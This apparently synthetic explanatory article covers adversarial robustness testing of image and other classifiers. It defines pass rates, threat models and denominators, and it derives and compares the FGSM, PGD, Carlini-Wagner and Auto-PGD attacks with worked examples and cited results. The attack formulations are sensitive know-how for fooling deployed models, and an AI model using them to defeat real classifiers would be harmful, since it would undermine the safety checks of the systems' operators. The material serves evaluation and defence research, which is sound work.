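# Testing Deployed Models with FGSM and PGD Attacks: What Pass-Rate Thresholds Show

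## What is adversarial input testing, and what does a pass rate count?

Adversarial input testing measures how often a machine-learning model still gives the right answer after someone has deliberately altered its inputs to make it fail. A team takes test inputs with known answers, runs one or more attack algorithms on them, and counts the inputs the model still gets right. Teams often do this before releasing a model, and some require a minimum share of right answers. Almost every such test uses two attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). Both attacks and most of the field's vocabulary come from research on image classifiers.

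### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has ten labels, including "cat" and "truck". Its images measure 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives each image as a list of 3,072 numbers. A neural network computes a probability for each label and returns the most probable label.

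The loss measures how wrong the model is on one input. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. During training, an algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters (how fast the loss would change as each parameter changes) and shifts the parameters to reduce the loss.

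An attacker can hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gives another list of 3,072 numbers, one per colour value, each showing whether brightening that value slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that this takes little compute, because backpropagation, the standard training procedure, already performs nearly all of the calculation. FGSM changes the image in one step along the signs of those numbers, and PGD takes many smaller steps.

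### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a well-chosen change, too small to see, could switch a network's prediction on a test image almost at will. The same altered images tended to fool other networks, including ones trained on different data. The idea is older than the term. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency NIST's taxonomy of attacks, traces it back at least to work on spam filters in 2004.

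Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple arithmetic explanation for why invisible changes matter so much. Suppose a model's response is roughly a weighted sum of *n* input values, and the weights have an average size of *m*. Changing every input value by a tiny amount ε, in the direction that increases the sum, increases it by ε × *m* × *n*. Each change is invisible, but there are thousands of them and their effects add up. This is probably only part of the reason. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained classifiers on the same pictures at four resolutions and found that adversarial examples became easier to make as resolution rose, but they leave open whether geometry or network architecture is the main cause.

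Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but none after a strong set of attacks has altered them.

### The threat model

A threat model spells out the "stated limits" in the definition. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For an image test, the threat model specifies a norm, a budget ε, what the attacker knows, and what counts as success.

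The norm measures the size of a change, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use. Under the L-infinity norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single value. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 brightness levels each. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An attacker could use all of it to change one colour value by half the full range, or spread it evenly and change each value by only about 2.3 levels. Neither budget contains the other, because the single large change breaks the 8/255 limit, while a change of 8 levels everywhere has an L2 size of about 1.74, well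 above 0.5.

These numbers are conventions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant image classifiers, fixed 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. They chose budgets from earlier work that were small enough to leave every image's true label unchanged. A large enough budget makes the test meaningless. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn any image into a plain grey square, and no classifier can do better than guess. Limiting the attacker to small changes also doesn't suit every task. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware, where the attacker may rewrite a program as much as they like as long as it still does its damage.

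Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between grey-box, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Most outsiders are closer to the black-box case, but researchers prefer white-box tests because a model that really withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less.

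An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. Sometimes only one kind of error counts. For example, the operator of a malware filter cares much more about malicious files that pass as harmless than about the reverse.

Changing any of the four entries changes what the test measures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, concludes that success rates from different threat models or attack objectives are not directly comparable. A "70% pass rate" means almost nothing unless the norm and ε are also reported.

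### The pass rate and why attacks overstate it

With a threat model in place, the pass rate has an exact definition. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x_i$ for the *i*-th of $N$ test inputs, $y_i$ for its correct label, and $\delta$ for a change to the input. Then

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\,\big],$$

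where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. In words: an input passes if the model labels it correctly under every permitted change, and the pass rate is the share of test inputs that pass. The research literature calls this robust accuracy. No change at all is also a permitted change, so an input that the model gets wrong from the start can never pass, and the pass rate can never exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right.

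Nobody can test every permitted version of an image. At a limit of 8/255, counting only whole brightness levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which gives roughly 10<sup>3,780</sup> permitted versions. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

Random sampling is a poor substitute for an attack because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the system would almost certainly look perfect. An attack instead searches deliberately for the failure, usually by following the gradient.

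But the two outcomes of a search carry different weight. If the attack finds a permitted change that makes the model wrong, the matter is settled, because the adversarial example is there for anyone to check. If the attack finds nothing, then the few dozen or few thousand changes it tried have failed, and the rest remain untested. Some inputs that contribute a 1 to the measured score therefore deserve a 0, while no input suffers the opposite mistake. The measured pass rate is an upper bound on the true one. (Certificates, which prove that no permitted change to an input alters the answer, bound it from below.)

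A pass rate can be well above the accuracy that a stronger attack would leave. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports several attacks on one CIFAR-10 classifier, all with white-box access and the same L-infinity budget of 8 brightness levels. The classifier got 87.3% of the unaltered images right. As the attacks searched more effectively, the same model's score fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Under a release rule of "at least 50%", it would pass with FGSM, just pass with seven-step PGD and fail with twenty-step PGD. Its worst-case accuracy within this budget could be lower still, because 45.8% is only the lowest score these three attacks found.

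### One test, several percentages

The pass rate also depends on the denominator, whatever the strength of the attack. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, the attack runs on those 900, and the model still gets 720 right. The pass rate is 80% if it counts only the 900 attacked images and 72% if it counts all 1,000.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
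| Pass rate (robust accuracy) | 720 of 1,000 | 72% |
| Accuracy among the originally correct | 720 of 900 | 80% |
| Attack success among the originally correct | 180 of 900 | 20% |
| Fall in accuracy | 90% minus 72% | 18 points |

If the release document requires "75% accuracy under attack", the model fails on the second row and passes on the third. A limit on the fall in accuracy is ambiguous in the same way. Under "a drop of no more than 19%", the model passes if the drop is measured in percentage points (18) but fails if it is measured relative to accuracy without the attack (20%).

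The names in use don't reliably show which accuracy is meant. In the documentation of HEART, a software library for testing models against attacks, "robust performance" counts all samples, and "adversarial performance" counts only those that the model got right before the attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" for the figure over all samples, which HEART calls robust. By a formula in their paper, accuracy after the attack must equal clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate, so readers can check any report that gives all three numbers. Here, 0.90 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.72.

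That check works only if the denominator for attack success is the number of originally correct inputs, and some papers use a different one. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides successful attacks by all samples, which would make the success rate in the example 18% (180 of 1,000). *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) also averages over all inputs, but counts every changed prediction as a success, even a change from one wrong label to another. If the attack in the example also ran on the 100 images the model originally misclassified, this rate could be anywhere from 18% to 28%. It is guaranteed to equal one minus the pass rate only when clean accuracy is 100%.

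One decent reason to leave out inputs the model got wrong before the attack is that robust accuracy mixes how good the model was to begin with and how well it resists attack, as Djilani and colleagues observe. Suppose one model has 95% clean accuracy and a 70% pass rate over all inputs, and another has 80% and 68%. The first has the higher pass rate, but the second keeps 85% of its correct answers under attack, compared with about 74% for the first. A researcher who wants to know which training method resists attacks better should therefore look at the second model. For a release decision, the pass rate over all inputs is safer, because a wrong answer is just as bad for the user whether or not the attack caused it.

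HEART's documentation also suggests subtracting adversarial accuracy from clean accuracy as a sign of robustness. This is a mistake because the two figures have different denominators. In the example the difference is 10 points, but if the attack had not fooled the model on any image, adversarial accuracy would be 100% and the difference would be minus 10 points.

The choice of denominator can decide whether a model is released, because strong models score well below 100%. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of attack-resistant models with ordinary ones, reports 82–94% clean accuracy for the resistant CIFAR-10 models it covers, and 27–64% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255. None of them would meet a 75% threshold on the pass rate.

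### Static suites and adaptive attacks

Most release tests use a static suite, which is a set of attacks or ready-made altered inputs fixed in advance. Such a suite takes few resources to run, is repeatable, and puts every model through the same procedure. If it contains several attacks, an input should count as passed only if none of them fools the model, since different attacks often succeed on different inputs. In the running example, two attacks might each fool the model on 180 images, with 120 in common. Together they fool it on 240, so the pass rate falls from 72% to 66%.

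An adaptive attack is designed to get around the defence of the particular model under test. A defence is any change to training, architecture or input handling that is meant to make attacks fail. For example, if the defence rounds pixel values so that gradients vanish, the attacker can compute the gradients as if there were no rounding. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive. PGD with default settings uses the target's own gradients, but it still belongs to a static suite if nobody has checked whether those gradients are useful against this defence.

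Carlini and colleagues call a defence's success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". They consider testing with only these attacks to be of very limited value, because existing attacks and their settings were developed against earlier defences and may not work properly on a new one. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, classes any study that tries only a fixed perturbation on a fixed defence as non-adaptive, and holds that such a study cannot support a claim of robustness against an attacker who knows the defence or can keep trying.

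## How do FGSM and PGD find inputs that fool a model?

FGSM and PGD both look for an adversarial example by searching for the permitted change to an input that makes the model's loss as large as possible. FGSM takes a single step, which assumes that the loss rises linearly, while PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

### FGSM

Write $L(x,y)$ for the loss on input $x$ with correct label $y$, and $g_i$ for the gradient with respect to the *i*-th input value. For a small change $\delta$,

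$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker may set each $\delta_i$ anywhere between −ε and +ε. Each one appears in its own term of the sum, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. The term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest at +ε if $g_i$ is positive and at −ε if it is negative. Doing this for every input value gives the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method:

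$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

FGSM uses the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size. If two entries are 0.3 and −0.002 and ε is 0.1, FGSM changes the corresponding input values by +0.1 and −0.1, even though the second change barely raises the loss. An L-infinity budget limits each value separately, so changing one value less doesn't allow a larger change to another. With an L2 budget, which limits the overall length of the change, the attacker can make that trade, and the best step is the gradient scaled to length ε.

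*Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the machine-learning library PyTorch, implements FGSM in a few lines of code. The code computes the gradient, takes its sign, multiplies that by ε, adds the result to the image and clips every pixel to the valid range of 0 to 1. It is easy to apply ε on the wrong scale. The tutorial's model rescales each pixel by subtracting 0.1307 and dividing by 0.3081, and the code undoes this before it adds ε. A tester who added 0.1 to the rescaled values would change the real pixels by only about 0.03, and the model would look much more robust than it is.

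The tutorial's target is an ordinary classifier for MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The classifier gets 98.7% of the unaltered images right, but under FGSM its accuracy falls to 90.6% at ε = 0.1, 55.8% at 0.2 and 16.5% at 0.3.

### Why one step can be enough

For a linear model with two labels, the straight-line approximation does not weaken the attack. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of 100 input values and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Each weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and the score on a clean input is +0.5. With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves each input value by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score. Each move lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so all 100 moves lower it by 1.0, to −0.5, and the answer flips. No other permitted change can lower the score further.

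Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value changes by +0.1 or −0.1, most of the 100 contributions cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.1 (the square root of 100, times 0.01). Flipping the answer requires a change five times that size, and fewer than one in three million random patterns produce one. The gap widens with more inputs, because the aligned change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random change grows only with its square root.

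Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. They also attacked models that classify all ten digits, using the same ε. A shallow softmax classifier, which computes one weighted sum per digit and picks the largest, misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images. A maxout network, a deeper model whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. These are small models from 2014 with little or no protection, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

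They took this as evidence that neural networks fail because they behave too much like linear models. Two further experiments support this explanation. When they moved an image of a 4 steadily along the FGSM direction, the network's score for each digit changed in nearly straight segments, and its wrong answers persisted over wide ranges of ε. They also tested a highly nonlinear network, whose units respond to an input's distance from a stored pattern. FGSM still caused errors on 55.4% of images, but the network's average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Training on random noise gave no useful protection. Maxout networks trained on noisy images had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under FGSM, depending on the kind of noise.

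Linearity doesn't fully explain adversarial examples, though. Mądry and colleagues found some in which the change to the image points, on balance, against the gradient at the original image. Under the linear approximation, these changes should lower the loss, so FGSM would never try them.

### PGD

PGD repeats a smaller version of the FGSM step and checks its direction as it goes. Under an L-infinity budget it works as follows:

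1. Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to every input value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a fixed step size α, in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the limit, and clip it to the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Restart from a new random point, and count the input as failed if any run fools the model.

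In symbols, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big),$$

where Π stands for the fourth item, the projection. If a pixel started at brightness 100, the budget is 8 levels, and the pixel now stands at 107, a step of 2 takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slight misnomer. It descends on the loss with a minus sign in front.) A typical recent setup is that of Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a study of PGD on small images of clothing: 20 steps of ε/4 each, with three random starts per image and the worst result kept.

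The random start mainly makes restarts useful, since without it every run would follow the same path. It can either strengthen or weaken a short attack. Mądry and colleagues tried a small random jump followed by a single FGSM step on two CIFAR-10 networks, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8 brightness levels. Compared with plain FGSM, adding the jump lowered accuracy from 32.7% to 25.1% on an ordinary network but raised it from 56.1% to 60.3% on a network trained to resist attacks.

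A one-dimensional example shows what the small steps add. Suppose the attacker can change only one value, by at most ε = 0.1, and the model's margin (its score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other) is

$$m(\delta) = |\delta - 0.04| - 0.02 .$$

The model is right when the margin is positive. The margin is 0.02 on the clean input (δ = 0) and negative only when δ is between 0.02 and 0.06. Because the margin falls as δ increases from 0, FGSM adds the full budget in one step and lands at δ = 0.1. The margin there is 0.04, so the model still passes, and by more than it did before the attack. PGD takes steps of 0.01 from the same starting point and reaches δ = 0.03 on the third step, where the margin is −0.01 and the model fails.

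The same example shows how PGD can go wrong. With a step size of 0.1, it moves from 0 to 0.1, where the slope points the other way, then back to 0, and repeats this forever without finding a failure. With a step size of 0.05, it alternates between 0.05, where the model fails, and 0, where it passes. A program that checks the answer only after the last step would report a pass after 20 steps and a failure after 21. Durgule describes checking only the final point as standard practice. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind study, uses a version of PGD that avoids this problem by checking after every step and keeping the worst point.

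PGD can also miss failures if it takes too few steps. Ten steps of 0.01 cover a distance of 0.1, so a run that starts below −0.08 stops before it reaches the failures. One in ten random starts is in that range. Adding a second independent start reduces the chance of missing the failures to one in a hundred.

### Training against the attack

PGD became the standard attack partly because Mądry and colleagues also used it as a defence. They wrote the aim of adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked versions of its training inputs, as a problem with two nested parts:

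$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the permitted change with the highest loss for fixed parameters θ. The outer part is the training, which chooses the parameters that make this worst-case loss small on average. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 brightness levels each, with a budget of 8.

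Adversarial training with FGSM goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained a maxout network on an equal mix of clean-image and FGSM losses. Its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although networks trained on FGSM examples can still fail badly under PGD. Training on PGD examples extended the gain to stronger attacks. The large CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 3.5% for the same architecture with ordinary training, but its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 87.3% instead of 95.2%.

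The formula is appealing because a perfect solution would give a guarantee: if the loss is small even at the worst permitted change, no permitted change fools the model. But PGD returns only the worst change it finds, so the guarantee fails if the search misses a change that fools the model.

The theory of the outer part also has a gap. Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, to argue that lowering the loss at the worst-case example also lowers the worst-case loss. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in which such an update raises the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. They also found that ordinary PGD training still works better than their corrected method on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two very common components. Current theory can't explain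 this result. The case for adversarial training with PGD therefore rests mainly on its success in experiments.

### Does PGD stand for every gradient attack?

A loss surface can have many peaks, and PGD climbs whichever one it starts near. Mądry and colleagues argued that this matters less than expected. When they ran PGD from different random starts, the loss rose quickly, levelled off, and ended at similar heights. With 100,000 starts per image on a handful of test images, the final losses again clustered tightly, with no outliers. The end points lay about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the loss dipped along the straight lines between them, so the runs had found more than one peak.

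From this they conjectured that no "first-order" attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will find much higher peaks than PGD does. If the conjecture holds, a model that withstands PGD withstands every first-order attack. They compare this to cryptography, where a secure system only has to withstand attackers with limited computing time.

If one of those images has a much higher peak that all 100,000 random starts missed, a random start probably leads there less than about three times in 100,000. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that such isolated peaks may exist. The experiment is good evidence for the images and models it tested, but it doesn't show what would happen with other images, other models, or attackers who don't use gradients. It also measured cross-entropy loss, while a pass rate counts correct labels, and a small difference in loss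 can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Gowal and colleagues ran what amounts to a test of the conjecture on models that Mądry's group had published as an open challenge. The MNIST model's listed accuracy was 89.62% under PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts. Careful tuning, 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts lowered it to 88.21%. The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 45.21% to 44.51% with much longer runs, and to 44.03% when they also changed the loss. Far more computation therefore lowered the accuracy of these two models by less than two points. A third model, trained with a related method called TRADES, lost more, falling from a listed accuracy of 56.53% to 53.07%.

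The choice of loss matters because an attack can pursue a wrong label that cannot win within the budget. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that has three labels and a single input value. Raising the input brings one wrong label closer to winning, but only lowering it can produce a failure within the budget, by making the other wrong label win. An attack on the margin moves towards whichever wrong label is nearer at its random start, so half of all starts lead in the direction with no failure, and two starts find the failure only 75% of the time. In a million trials with random three-label linear models, PGD with two restarts succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where a failure existed. Running the attack on each wrong label separately finds every failure in a linear model. FGSM is therefore exact for linear models only when there are two labels.

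The attack's loss function can matter much more on newer defences. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, tested an add-on that rescales a network's internal signals. With it, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 57.01% accuracy under 100-step PGD, 9.5 points more than without it. Its accuracy was 52.33% under C&W, a gradient attack that uses a different loss, and 47.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes a self-tuning version of PGD. Under AutoAttack, its lead over the network without the add-on shrank to 3.0 points. An older add-on in the same comparison, CAS, raised accuracy by 1.4 points under 100-step PGD but lowered it by 0.9 points under AutoAttack.

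These results weaken the practical conclusion people usually draw from the conjecture, but they don't strictly refute the conjecture itself, which concerns the peaks of a given loss and not the model's accuracy at those peaks. A PGD score on one loss is a decent guide to robustness for the models Mądry and colleagues trained, but a much poorer one for a model with an unfamiliar defence.

### One model, many scores

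Even when the loss stays the same, the result depends on the number of steps and restarts. The table shows white-box results for the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, at ε = 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, alongside the scores already given for their CIFAR-10 network at 8 brightness levels.

| Model | Attack | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 95.6% |
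| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The model misclassifies 4.4% of the MNIST images under FGSM and 10.7% under the strongest PGD run, more than twice as many. On CIFAR-10, its score is 10.3 points lower under 20-step PGD than under FGSM. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, selected ten models from RobustBench to span the range from a baseline to the state of the art at the same budget, and their scores run from 43.21% to 70.69%. Changing the attack can therefore shift one model's score by more than a third of the gap between the weakest and strongest of the ten.

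Step size gets less attention, and a poor choice can make PGD weaker than FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found this with a small neural network that detects attacks in records of network traffic. They averaged its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

| Attack | Step size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | 0.713 |
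| PGD, 10 steps | 0.005 | 0.776 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.761 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.02 | 0.724 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.679 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.10 | 0.674 |

They attribute PGD's weak results to the way the projection clips small steps on network traffic, but their explanation treats ten steps of 0.01 as adding up to 0.30, when they add up to 0.10. At any budget above 0.10, PGD runs out of steps before it reaches the limit, while FGSM reaches it in one step. The same thing would happen with images, so the problem isn't specific to network traffic.

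A quick check of PGD settings is to multiply the number of steps by the step size and compare the result with ε. Durgule's 20 steps of ε/4 can move an input a total of five times ε, and the 100 steps of 2/255 in *Auto-ART* can move it 25 times an ε of 8/255. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend a step size of ε divided by the number of steps, which is just enough to reach the limit from the original input if the gradient never changes sign. That leaves no spare steps for reversing direction, which is the main thing PGD can do that FGSM can't.

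Testers can also raise the number of steps and restarts until the score stops falling. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a training method that reuses old adversarial examples, reports only a nominal drop in accuracy from more steps or restarts, and takes this as a sign that the attack has reached its full strength. This check catches an attack that stopped too early but can miss one that is stuck. Gowal and colleagues found that ordinary PGD stopped improving on four CIFAR-10 models however many restarts they added. Targeting each wrong label in turn, with one restart per label, worked better than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts. The loss curve is no better as a guide. Durgule found similar average curves for adversarially trained models whose accuracy under attack differed substantially.

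### Beyond the training budget

Adversarial training protects a model up to the ε used in training, and the protection can end abruptly beyond it. Mądry and colleagues report that their MNIST network, trained at ε = 0.3, does as well or better at smaller values of ε, but its accuracy drops sharply soon after 0.3. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) reports that at ε = 0.4, under FGSM and an iterated version of it, the network gets 2.6% of the images right. A network trained with the paper's own method, which doesn't fix an ε in advance, gets 76.3% right.

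This seems to be because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a model can ignore most small changes by rounding each pixel to one or the other. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that at budgets up to 0.3, an attack can change at most 6% of the pixels after rounding, and that an ordinary network with rounded inputs resists attacks about as well as the one Mądry and colleagues trained. Their network had learned something similar by itself. They found that only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were in use, and that each just scaled the image and cut off values below a threshold. Such a filter completely blocks changes to dark pixels until the budget is large enough to push them over the threshold, after which it stops helping.

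Training with a larger budget moves the sharp drop in accuracy to a higher ε but doesn't remove it. In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, a network trained in the same way at ε = 0.4 for 150 epochs was more accurate than the original between 0.3 and 0.4 but less accurate below 0.3, and its accuracy still dropped sharply after 0.4. The ordinary MNIST model in Inkawhich's tutorial loses accuracy steadily as ε grows. A team can't tell from a pass rate at a single ε whether its model's accuracy drops sharply or declines steadily. If the team tests an adversarially trained model only at the training budget, it measures accuracy just before the likely drop. Testing at several values of ε, including some above the training value, would show which pattern the model follows.

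### What a PGD result has to state

Researchers usually write PGD settings in shorthand that omits details. "PGD-20" gives only the number of steps. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses "PGD-10×5" to mean ten steps and five restarts, but runs all five restarts at each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10. Each image therefore gets ten PGD runs plus a one-step attack, though a reader who saw only the label would probably assume five runs.

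Default settings don't solve the problem either. Gowal and colleagues report that the popular combination of gradient signs, cross-entropy loss and a fixed step of about ε/10 often gives reasonable results, but was never the best choice on any dataset or model they tried over a year of tests. They usually start with the margin loss, a step size that shrinks during the run, and Adam, a common training algorithm that adapts its steps, in place of the sign. Even these settings need tuning for each model. Some choices matter less if the goal is only to rank models. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* ranked 20 image encoders in almost the same order with one restart as with five, using its own measure. But a threshold depends on the score itself, and 20 restarts lowered the score of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network by 2.5 to 2.8 points.

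"The model passed PGD" therefore means very little without ε, the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts and the loss. A usable requirement could, for example, be that the model classifies at least 45% of all test images correctly under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, 100 steps of 2/255 and 20 random restarts. The attack would be run once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the margin loss, and an image would fail if any step of any run fools the model.

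## Which other attacks belong in a test suite, and what does each one add?

A model can pass a PGD test because the tester chose a poor step size, the loss gave a useless gradient, or no gradient points towards the failures. The result also holds for only one ε. Each attack below addresses one of these problems. AutoAttack, the most widely used suite, combines four attacks.

### The smallest change that works

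PGD fixes the budget and pushes the loss as high as it can within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and searched for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label *t*. Write $z_i$ for the model's raw score for label *i*, known as a logit, which the network converts into a probability in its last step. The L2 version of their attack minimises

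$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\ 0\Big).$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive until label *t* has the highest score, and zero after that. A larger constant *c* gives more weight to success relative to keeping the change small, so the attack tries several values and keeps the smallest change that worked. Carlini and Wagner built similar attacks for the L-infinity norm and for the number of changed pixels.

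Searching for the smallest change that fools the model gives a distance for each image, so a tester can calculate the pass rate at any budget. Suppose the smallest successful changes for five images, under the L-infinity norm, are 0 (the model was wrong from the start), 3, 5, 9 and 14 brightness levels. The pass rate is then 60% at a budget of 4 levels, 40% at 8 and 20% at 12. These distances would reveal a sharp drop just beyond the training budget, like the one in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, without a separate test at each ε. The search can miss smaller changes, so each distance is an upper bound on the true one.

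Carlini and Wagner mainly targeted defensive distillation, a defence that trains one network on the output probabilities of another. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on 100% of images. The 100% figure alone is weak evidence that distillation fails, because an attack with no size limit can eventually fool almost any model. But Carlini and Wagner also compared distilled networks with ordinary ones and found that distillation gave little extra protection.

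"C&W" in a test report may refer to a different attack, because some papers take only the loss from the original attack (the margin with its sign reversed) and use it with a fixed budget. The "C&W" of Gonçalves and colleagues, for example, takes 30 steps of ε/10 at ε = 8/255. Such a test gives a pass rate at one ε but does not measure distances.

### Auto-PGD sets its own step size

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD removes the fixed step size, so the tester chooses only the number of steps.

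Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress at steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change there. A run that bounces back and forth over a peak raises the loss on only about half its steps, so the first rule shortens the step and reduces the bouncing. After each halving, the attack returns to the best point so far. The early steps therefore explore widely, and the later ones search near that point. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, which smooths the path.

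Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without this smoothing) on 43 models, using the same number of steps and restarts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy and on 37 with the margin loss. The average gain was small; with cross-entropy, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best single version of PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Most of the models on which Auto-PGD did worse had misleading gradients, and PGD's 2ε steps worked better there because they were large enough to act as a crude random search.

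### A loss that ignores the scale of the outputs

Changing the loss made a bigger difference. With the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, Auto-PGD's average on the same 43 models fell from 54.00% to 48.53%.

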